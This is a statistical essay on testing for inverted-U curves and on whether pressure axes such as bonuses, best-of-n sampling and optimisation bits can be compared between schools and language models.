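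Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, gives the real example of a study of 188 employee-supervisor pairs, which reported that creativity peaks at a moderate use of AI. Employees rated their own use from 1 to 7, and supervisors rated the employees' creativity. About 38 per cent of the employees were between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10 per cent were between 6 and 7. A quadratic curve cannot rise and then stay level, so fitting the steep rise among light users forced it to bend down among heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the inverted U disappeared. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, likewise explains that a least-squares fit gives priority to the regions with the most observations, so its shape elsewhere may be little more than extrapolation.

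### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. An inverted U requires the first line to rise significantly and the second to fall significantly. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates an average slope.

The hard part is choosing where to split the data. Simonsohn's current code, *R/twolines.R*, does it as follows for an inverted U:

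1. Fit a flexible smooth curve to all the data.
2. Find the highest point of that curve within the middle 80 per cent of the observations.
3. Mark the "flat" region around it, which contains every observation where the fitted value plus one standard error exceeds that highest point.
4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit two lines, and record the size of each slope divided by its standard error. Call these z₁ and z₂.
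5. Move the split to the quantile z₂/(z₁ + z₂) of the flat region and fit the final two lines.

Simonsohn calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure because it moves data from the stronger line to the weaker one. If z₁ is 6 and z₂ is 2, the quantile is 0.25, so the split moves from the middle of the flat region towards its lower end and the second line gains observations. The code reports an inverted U only if the slopes have opposite signs and both p-values are below 0.05. On the AI-use data, the test gave p = 0.81.

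Choosing a split from the same data can raise the rate of false positives. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) discusses this problem for studies that try every possible split and keep the best fit. Simonsohn used simulations to check the two-lines test, but in 2017 Yair Heller found a case where it gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. The true curve had a flat segment where the data were noisier than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary along the axis. In a comment on the blog post *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), Dean Eckles pointed out that the test was supported by heuristic arguments and simulations, not a proof. The journal that published the 2018 article also issued a two-page *Corrigendum* (2019), so it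 is best to read the two together and use the current code.

Ganz (2022), in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, proposes a rival method, Goldilocks, that fits three models. One allows several turns and is too flexible, one allows none and is too rigid, and the third allows exactly one. Ganz compared Goldilocks with the two-lines test on more than 200,000 datasets simulated from 405 curves that either rose throughout or had an inverted-U shape. Goldilocks controlled false positives better and detected more real peaks, and combining the two methods brought further gains. This evidence also comes from simulations, so it applies most directly to data like those Ganz simulated.

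A faulty test can still lead to a correct conclusion. In an economics paper, Aghion and colleagues (2005) used a quadratic form to argue that innovation peaks at moderate competition. Andrew Gelman suspects in *questions about statistical claims in paper from recent nobel prize winners* (2025) that the quadratic form produced the inverted U. But Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, had already applied an early version of the two-lines test to the paper's data, and the second line clearly sloped down (z = −3.75).

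### The two lines depend on the axis

The slopes in the two-lines test depend on the distances between levels, even though the test doesn't assume a formula for the curve. Suppose the data above the split come from best-of-n with 10, 100 and 1,000 samples, and the true outcomes are 70, 55 and 65. Against log n, the three levels are evenly spaced, and the line falls by 2.5 points for each tenfold increase. Against n itself, the levels 10 and 100 are close together at one end, and the line rises by about 1.5 points per thousand samples. A researcher could therefore find the second half of an inverted U on one axis and not on the other.

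If the outcomes above the split fall at every step, the slope is negative under every monotone rescaling of the pressure axis, but its p-value depends on the spacing between levels. The smooth curve that determines the split also depends on that spacing. One remedy is to number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on before running the test, which makes the result the same under every monotone rescaling. The result still depends on which levels the researcher chose.

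With only three levels and equal groups, the spacing between levels doesn't affect the test's result. The split has to be at the middle level, so each line joins two levels. Moving those levels further apart shrinks the slope and its standard error by the same factor, which leaves the p-value unchanged. The test then amounts to comparing the middle level with each end.

### Tests that need only the order of levels

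That comparison also works with more than three levels. If the true outcome at some middle level is higher than at both the lowest and the highest level, the curve's highest value cannot be at either end. A researcher can choose a middle level in advance, run a one-sided test against each end, and report a peak only if both tests are significant at 5 per cent. Using two tests does not require a stricter threshold, because if the middle level is not truly above both ends, at least one of the differences is zero or negative, and its test has at most a 5 per cent chance of being significant. For a flat curve with equal groups and normal errors, both tests are significant about 1.2 per cent of the time.

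Choosing the middle level after seeing the results requires a correction. Ten levels give eight candidates for the middle level, so a simple correction divides 5 per cent by eight and requires both p-values to be below 0.00625. One can instead find the turning point in one half of the data and test it in the other half. Quent (2021) explores this approach for Bayesian models in *Finding a U-shape with Bayesian interrupted regression*.

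These comparisons need large samples when the fall is small. A study needs about 310 independent pupils at each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two levels, and more to have the same chance of passing both tests. Pupils in the same school share teachers, so their results are not independent and a real study would need more pupils still.

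The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses ranks to check for an upward trend. It takes every pair of observations from different levels, counts how often the one at higher pressure has the higher outcome, and compares this count with the counts from random reorderings of the data. With one average for each of four levels, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. Individual observations allow much smaller p-values. With three schools at each of three levels, there are 1,680 ways to distribute nine different outcomes among the levels, so a perfect ordering has a p-value of 1/1,680.

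But a significant trend doesn't prove a steady rise. Suppose the outcomes at six increasing pressure levels rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, where 1 is the lowest. Of the 15 pairs, 14 are in rising order, and only 6 of the 720 possible orders do at least as well, so the p-value is 0.008. The test rejects a flat curve, but the outcome falls at the last step, and the test doesn't settle whether there is a peak at the fifth level.

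To establish a rise at every tested step, a researcher has to show that each level is higher than the one before. If each of three such comparisons has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time at best. Similarly, Kostyshak notes that comparing neighbouring levels to find a U-shape has little power around the turning point, because the curve is nearly flat there.

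A more practical approach is to assume that the curve never falls and look for evidence against it. If the assumption holds, the average over any group of lower levels cannot exceed the average over a group of higher ones. Baraud, Huet and Laurent test this in *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* by comparing blocks of neighbouring observations, with small blocks to catch brief falls and large blocks to catch slight but prolonged ones. They set the threshold by simulating flat curves, which produce the most false alarms. The test depends on the order of the levels but not their spacing, whereas their test for convexity depends on both. It assumes normal errors with equal variance, and if it finds no fall, there may still be one too small to detect.

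### Peaks beyond the highest level tested

An observed fall supports a peak, but a curve with no observed fall may still peak beyond the highest level tested. In Nelson and Simonsohn's early test, the second line fell significantly for basketball (p = 0.026), which supported the claim that a team can have too much talent. For soccer, the second line did not fall significantly (p = 0.53). More talent may never hurt a soccer team, or the fall may be small or begin at a concentration of talent that no team in the data reached.

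*Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* gives an example where the full curve is known, because the subject is a computer model of the visual system. The researchers varied the model's "gain", which represents its level of arousal. Performance peaked at medium gain on difficult tasks and at higher gain on easy ones. An experiment that only tested gains up to the easy-task peak would have found a peak on difficult tasks and a steady rise on easy ones, although performance on both eventually declined.

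A finite experiment therefore cannot refute the claim that the true outcome falls at some level of pressure, because the fall could come at a higher level than any tested. One well-established fall would refute the opposite claim, that more pressure never lowers the true outcome, but no finite experiment can fully confirm that claim.

To make a claim about a peak refutable, researchers have to say in advance which curve they mean, which conditions they will hold fixed, how they will order the levels, by which level the fall should appear and how large it must be to count. Suppose the claim is that learning at a bonus of $100 will be at least 5 points below its highest value at the lower bonuses tested. If the confidence intervals rule out a fall of 5 points or more from any of the lower bonuses to $100, the claim is wrong. Without a minimum size, its defenders could always say that the fall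 was too small for the study to detect.

More levels also make it easier to refute the claim that a curve has at most one peak and no troughs. With exact measurements at three levels, the claim rules out only 2 of the 6 possible orders of the outcomes, the ones where the outcome at the middle level is lowest. With four levels it rules out 16 of 24, and with six, 688 of 720.

### The Yerkes–Dodson law

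A well-known inverted U in psychology shows what happens when these details are left open. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two passages by their brightness, giving them electric shocks for mistakes. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* that when the task was easy, telling black from white, learning improved steadily as the shocks grew stronger. When the mice had the harder task of telling black from grey, learning peaked at medium shocks.

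In the 1950s several leading psychologists described the relationship between arousal and performance as a single inverted U, without mentioning Yerkes and Dodson. Later writers named that curve the "Yerkes–Dodson law", and textbooks still print it. The axis also changed from the strength of a shock, which Yerkes and Dodson had varied and a researcher can set, to "arousal", which covers everything from drowsiness to panic. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, argue that the idea of a single scale of arousal has failed. *From law to folklore* finds no empirical basis for the law, but reports that managers still use it to justify maintaining or increasing stress at work.

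Arousal is such a loose axis that researchers can decide where people were on the curve after seeing how they performed. In *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance*, participants' arousal fell during a test session, but their recall did not change. The paper concludes that their arousal was within the optimal part of the curve. Better recall could have been explained by too much arousal at the start, and worse recall by drowsiness later. This experiment could not have counted against the inverted U, because the curve fits all three results.

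Extra conditions do not help if researchers can order them after seeing the results. Any three different outcomes form an interior peak if the researcher calls the condition with the best performance "medium arousal". With four conditions, performance rises to a single peak and then falls in six of the 24 possible orders, so a researcher who is free to choose the order can always find one that fits. Researchers can also explain a missing fall by saying that the task was easy. Diamond and colleagues concede that difficulty is subjective and hard to define by objective criteria.

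Recent work avoids this problem by measuring arousal separately from performance. The University of Amsterdam (2024) describes a study in which researchers used pupil size to measure people's arousal while they made decisions about sights and sounds. The researchers could therefore order the arousal levels without using the task results. Performance was best at moderate arousal, a finding Nieuwenhuis also discusses in *Arousal and performance*. The evidence comes from natural fluctuations in arousal during decision-making tasks, so it doesn't establish that employees work best under moderate stress.

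A researcher comparing school sanctions could do something similar by asking teachers to rank the sanctions by severity before anyone looks at the exam results. If the researcher instead labels the most effective sanction "moderate" after seeing the results, the data will show a peak whatever the teachers did.

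## What must be known about the axes before shapes can be compared?

To compare the curvature, exponents or peak locations of two gaming curves, researchers need to know which level on one pressure axis represents the same pressure as a given level on the other. The more they know about how the levels match, the more of each curve's shape they can compare.

A physical law can link the units on two axes. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, gives the example of Hooke's law, which relates a spring's stretch to the weight hanging from it, so anyone can re-mark a centimetre scale in grams. Nobody has found a similar law linking bonuses and pressure, and having a good unit on each axis, such as dollars and nats, does not supply that link.

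### From an increasing link to an identical axis

Suppose the true outcome, in points, is 10√p as pressure p rises from 0 to 4, then 24 − p until p = 16. The curve starts at 0, peaks at 20 and ends at 8. With a stricter audit, the peak comes at p = 16 instead of p = 4. The table shows what happens when a second axis, q, is related to p in different ways, where a and s are positive.

| What researchers know about the link | Example | Locations of the two peaks | Rising part of the curve | What survives |
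|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is increasing | q = log(1 + p) | 1.61 and 2.83 | 10√(e^q − 1) | turning values, order of levels |
| It is a power, q = apˢ | q = √p | 2 and 4 | 10q | the same, plus whether a curve is a power law |
| It is linear with an unknown zero, q = ap + b | q = 2p + 3 | 11 and 35 | 10√((q − 3)/2) | turning values, order of levels, direction of curvature, relative spacing |
| It is a change of unit, q = ap | q = 100p | 400 and 1,600 | √q | all of the above, plus exponents and ratios of peak locations |
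| The axes are identical | q = p | 4 and 16 | 10√q | everything |

In every row, the values 0, 20 and 8 are unchanged and the stricter audit's peak comes later, as the earlier proof for increasing links guarantees. The logarithmic link preserves little else. On the original axis the rise becomes less steep throughout, but on the logarithmic axis it becomes less steep only until p = 1 and then steepens until the peak.

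The power link changes the exponent of the rise from 1/2 to 1, so the rise still follows a power law but no longer has diminishing returns. Equal ratios between pressures also stay equal. Pressures of 1, 4 and 16, each four times the one before, become 1, 2 and 4, each twice the one before.

The linear link preserves the diminishing returns and the relative spacing. On both axes, the distance between the peaks is three times the distance from zero pressure to the earlier peak. But the rise now starts at q = 3, so it is no longer a power of q, and the ratio of the peak locations drops from 4 to about 3.2. Once researchers also know where zero pressure lies, only the unit is unknown, and they can recover both the exponent of 1/2 and the ratio of 4. They need identical axes to say that two curves peak at the same pressure, or that one more unit of pressure adds the same number of points to each.

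Researchers can sometimes derive a linear link from order alone. Hand describes *conjoint measurement*, which applies when, on some scale, two factors affect an outcome without interacting. Under certain conditions, the order of the outcomes then fixes a scale for each factor, apart from its unit and zero. If bonuses and threats of sanctions affected gaming in this way, results from many combinations of the two could yield an interval scale of pressure for schools. Two training settings might do the same for models. If researchers assumed that both scales measured the same quantity, they would have a linear link with an unknown zero, but conjoint measurement could not test that assumption.

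### Choosing one of n candidates

Some axes are identical without rescaling. An employer who tests n applicants and hires the top scorer does the same thing as a best-of-n system that scores n answers and returns the best. *The random analyst* (2026) applies a similar model to a researcher who tries many analyses of the same data and reports one. In all three cases n counts candidates, and Klein (2004) argues in *Skalentypen und Statistik* that counts have an absolute scale, which doesn't allow even a change of unit. A statement such as "the true outcome peaks at 50 applicants in hiring and at 500 answers in a language model" is therefore meaningful.

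For independent scores from a standard normal distribution, the expected highest score is

∫ x · n H(x)ⁿ⁻¹ h(x) dx,

where h is the normal density and H(x) is the probability that one candidate scores below x. The factor H(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other candidates do. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate it by the score that a single candidate stays below with probability 0.5264^(1/n). For n = 1,000 their formula gives 3.22, and the exact value is 3.24.

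If test scores and true values correlate at r, and the average true value rises linearly with the score, then each additional standard deviation of test score raises the average true value by r standard deviations. The expected gain is therefore r times the expected highest score.

| Candidates | Expected highest score | Gain in true value if r = 0.5 | Gain in true value if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
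| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that, unless the correlation is perfect, the top scorer becomes less likely to be the best candidate as n grows. An employer who considers more applicants can therefore hire better people on average but miss the best applicant more often.

*The random analyst* shows that searching a large enough family of analyses can amplify the dependence between the selection score and the error, even as that dependence shrinks to zero. With a correlation of r = 0.1, the best of 1,000 candidates gains 0.32 standard deviations. Gaining as much with r = 0.05 takes about ten billion candidates.

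The table assumes that every candidate comes from the same population, whatever n is. This holds for a language model's answers, but an employer who advertises more widely to attract more applicants may attract weaker ones. Applicants who expect more rivals may also practise for the test or exaggerate their experience, which changes r as well as the scores. The straight-line assumption can fail for both language models and hiring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cautious rule, which allows for errors with heavier tails, would require a correlation of 0.99995 before selecting the top 1 per cent.

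The employer must also be able to hire the top scorer. *Selection and Ordering Policies for Hiring Pipelines via Linear Programming* (2022) simulates a market in which better candidates have more offers. A candidate's value v lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of accepting an offer averages 1 − v, so candidates with v = 0.9 accept about one time in ten. If the best of ten applicants declines and the employer hires the runner-up, the expected test score drops from 1.54 to 1.00, slightly below the expected top score among four applicants.

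Finally, the employer has to see all the candidates before choosing. In one case in *The random analyst*, the analyst instead stops at the first result above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is high but the supply of candidates is large enough, the reported result ends up close to the threshold, and adding more candidates makes little difference.

### Could other axes serve both domains?

The number of candidates cannot measure the pressure from teachers' bonuses or reinforcement learning, because these change behaviour instead of choosing among finished candidates. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) notes that Claude Shannon's theory measures every kind of information in bits, and asks whether optimisation could have a similar common unit. KL divergence is a poor choice for this, since Gao and colleagues advise against using it even to compare two methods of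 optimising the same model.

One candidate for the pressure axis is the proxy score, measured in standard deviations of the scores before anyone applied pressure. To use it, an organisation would need records from before the incentive, or from similar units without it. The Kenyan prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula, while picking the better of two normal draws (best-of-2) gains 0.56 on average. Much of the spread in exam results comes from differences between pupils that teachers cannot change, so the smaller gain does not mean that the prizes exerted less pressure than best-of-2. The shape of the distribution also matters, because a score at least three standard deviations above the mean is about a one-in-740 event under a normal distribution and a one-in-55 event under an exponential one.

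In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes ranking all possible outcomes and finding the probability that an unoptimised process would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. The *optimisation power* in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability, so a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. If outcomes are ranked by the proxy, an increasing rescaling of the proxy doesn't change the result, because percentiles depend only on the order of the outcomes.

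For best-of-n without ties, the best answer reaches an average of

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / log 2 bits.

This is about 7.5 bits for n = 100, while the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. A single random answer, with no optimisation, averages 1.44 bits on the first scale, so zero on that scale does not correspond to zero pressure. For large n the two measures differ by a nearly constant 2.3 bits, so their relationship is almost linear, but their zeros differ.

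An organisation would need to know how often its staff would reach a given score without the incentive. With records from only 50 schools, it cannot measure rarity beyond one in 50, or 5.6 bits, and if no school scored as high, the estimate in bits is infinite. A developer, by contrast, can sample thousands of answers from the starting model. Yudkowsky concedes that for the vast majority of real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure.

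Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. In a later forum discussion, *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replied that it accounts for resources implicitly, since a system that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. This reply does not address the case where two methods reach the same percentile but one uses far more resources. If pressure means how hard someone is pushed, a teacher who struggles to reach the 90th percentile may be under more pressure than one who reaches it easily.

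Cost is the other obvious choice for the pressure axis. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) finds that when each assessment has a cost and both values and errors are normal, examining three candidates is worthwhile if examining any is. If each assessment costs c, the net gain is 0.564r − 2c for two candidates and 0.846r − 3c for three. The second is 1.5 times the first, so whenever examining two gives a positive net gain, examining three gives a larger one.

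Compute and bits cannot both measure pressure across methods. In best-of-n, each extra bit requires about twice as many samples, so compute grows exponentially with bits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) assumes that in training, bits are roughly proportional to the number of steps. If that is right, going from 10 to 20 bits roughly doubles the compute in training but multiplies it by about a thousand in best-of-n.

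To use a cost axis, an organisation would have to price staff time as well as bonuses. Even then, $40 of bonus need not create the same pressure as $40 of computing, because the bonus goes to the person under pressure while the computing is used for a search. More spending may not even mean more pressure. Wahi points out that adding one line to a model's instructions can change its behaviour substantially while a long addition may have little effect, so the change in behaviour need not increase with the size of the edit.

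### Should scale types restrict the analysis?

Many statisticians object to rules that forbid calculations because of a variable's scale type. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, describes a retired professor who sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. The first-year players complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician finds that these average 50.3, while all the numbers in the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16, and calculates that a gap this large has less than a 1 per cent probability under any distribution. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, which nobody may add or multiply, but the statistician replies that this makes no difference to the calculation.

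The story became a standard argument against scale types. Gaito likewise wrote in 1980 that scale properties play no part in the mathematical requirements of statistical procedures. But Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) show in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that the story is not a counterexample. The numbers are labels when they identify players, but the statistician wants to know whether someone has tampered with the machine. For that purpose, the average number measures the machine's bias, which Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue has an interval scale.

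Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, make a more practical objection. They describe a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived. When number 126 won, a guest checked it against her own ticket, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She had used the number first as a label and then as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question, and that a researcher who fixes it in advance will miss patterns. They recommend analysing the data first and then checking whether the scale the conclusion requires is reasonable.

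Hand replies that researchers may transform data as they like when looking for hypotheses, but not when testing a precise one, which has to be meaningful in the sense of Suppes and Zinnes. Hand also describes an *operational* view of measurement, in which a quantity is whatever the measuring procedure produces. On this view, "learning peaks at a bonus of $20" needs no theory of pressure, because it is a claim about bonuses.

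For gaming curves, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Neither side needs to forbid plotting dollars and nats side by side. But the conclusion that schools and models share diminishing returns in pressure requires a linear link between the two scales. Under Velleman and Wilkinson's own test, the researcher must ask whether that link is reasonable, and so far there is no evidence for it.

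### Would a recurring simple law be evidence?

A stronger objection to treating pressure as ordinal starts from a thought experiment by the statistician John Tukey, recalled by Velleman and Wilkinson. A badly calibrated postal balance puts parcels in the right order but distorts the differences between their weights. Tukey argued that converting the readings to a scale that behaves more simply would be better than treating weight as ordinal. Suppose one simple formula fitted gaming curves in schools, hospitals and language models, each on its usual pressure axis. If those axes distorted pressure, they would probably distort it differently in each domain, so the agreement would be hard to explain unless the axes measured something real.

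This is a good argument, but simplicity alone does not pick out one axis, because different scales are simple for different ways of combining things. Hand gives the example of electrical components, whose resistances add in series and whose conductances add in parallel. A ruler marked with squared lengths would also be simple to use if one always joined rods at right angles.

Rounds of selection can be combined. Choosing the best of ten candidates in each of ten groups, and then the best of the ten winners by the same scores, gives the best of all 100. The numbers of candidates multiply, so log n adds. This is a reason to measure pressure by log n, for both applicants and answers, before fitting any curve. Dollar amounts also add, but nobody has shown that a $40 bonus applies twice the pressure of a $20 bonus.

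A simple formula can also fit well without being the right law. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in log n to the expected highest score among n candidates, for n from 2 to 300, and the line accounts for 98.9 per cent of the variation. At ten billion candidates, the line gives 9.8 standard deviations, but the true value is 6.4.

Agreement is even easier to find when researchers can choose the axis. Suppose a researcher tries five formulas in three domains, with four possible axes in each domain, and each combination of formula, domain and axis has an independent 10 per cent chance of fitting well by accident. The chance that at least one formula fits in all three domains, on some axis in each, is about 19 per cent. If the researcher chooses one formula and one axis per domain in advance, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Readers often cannot tell how much freedom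 researchers had. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, found that more than half gave limited or no information about how they fitted their power laws.

The evidence would be much stronger if researchers fixed the formula and the axes before collecting data, then predicted outcomes at pressures outside the range used for fitting. They should also test several conditions on the same axis, because some rescaling will straighten any one rising curve but need not straighten a second. If two audits give gains of 10√p and 4√p, a √p axis straightens both. If the second gain is instead 4p^0.8, no power of p straightens both curves, so the proposed axis fails the test.

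Even if the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues passed such tests in schools, this would support, at most, the claim that the two pressure axes are related by a change of unit. Researchers could then compare exponents and the ratios of peak locations, but they could not say how many dollars match one nat, because the constants α and β depend on the unit and could differ between domains anyway.
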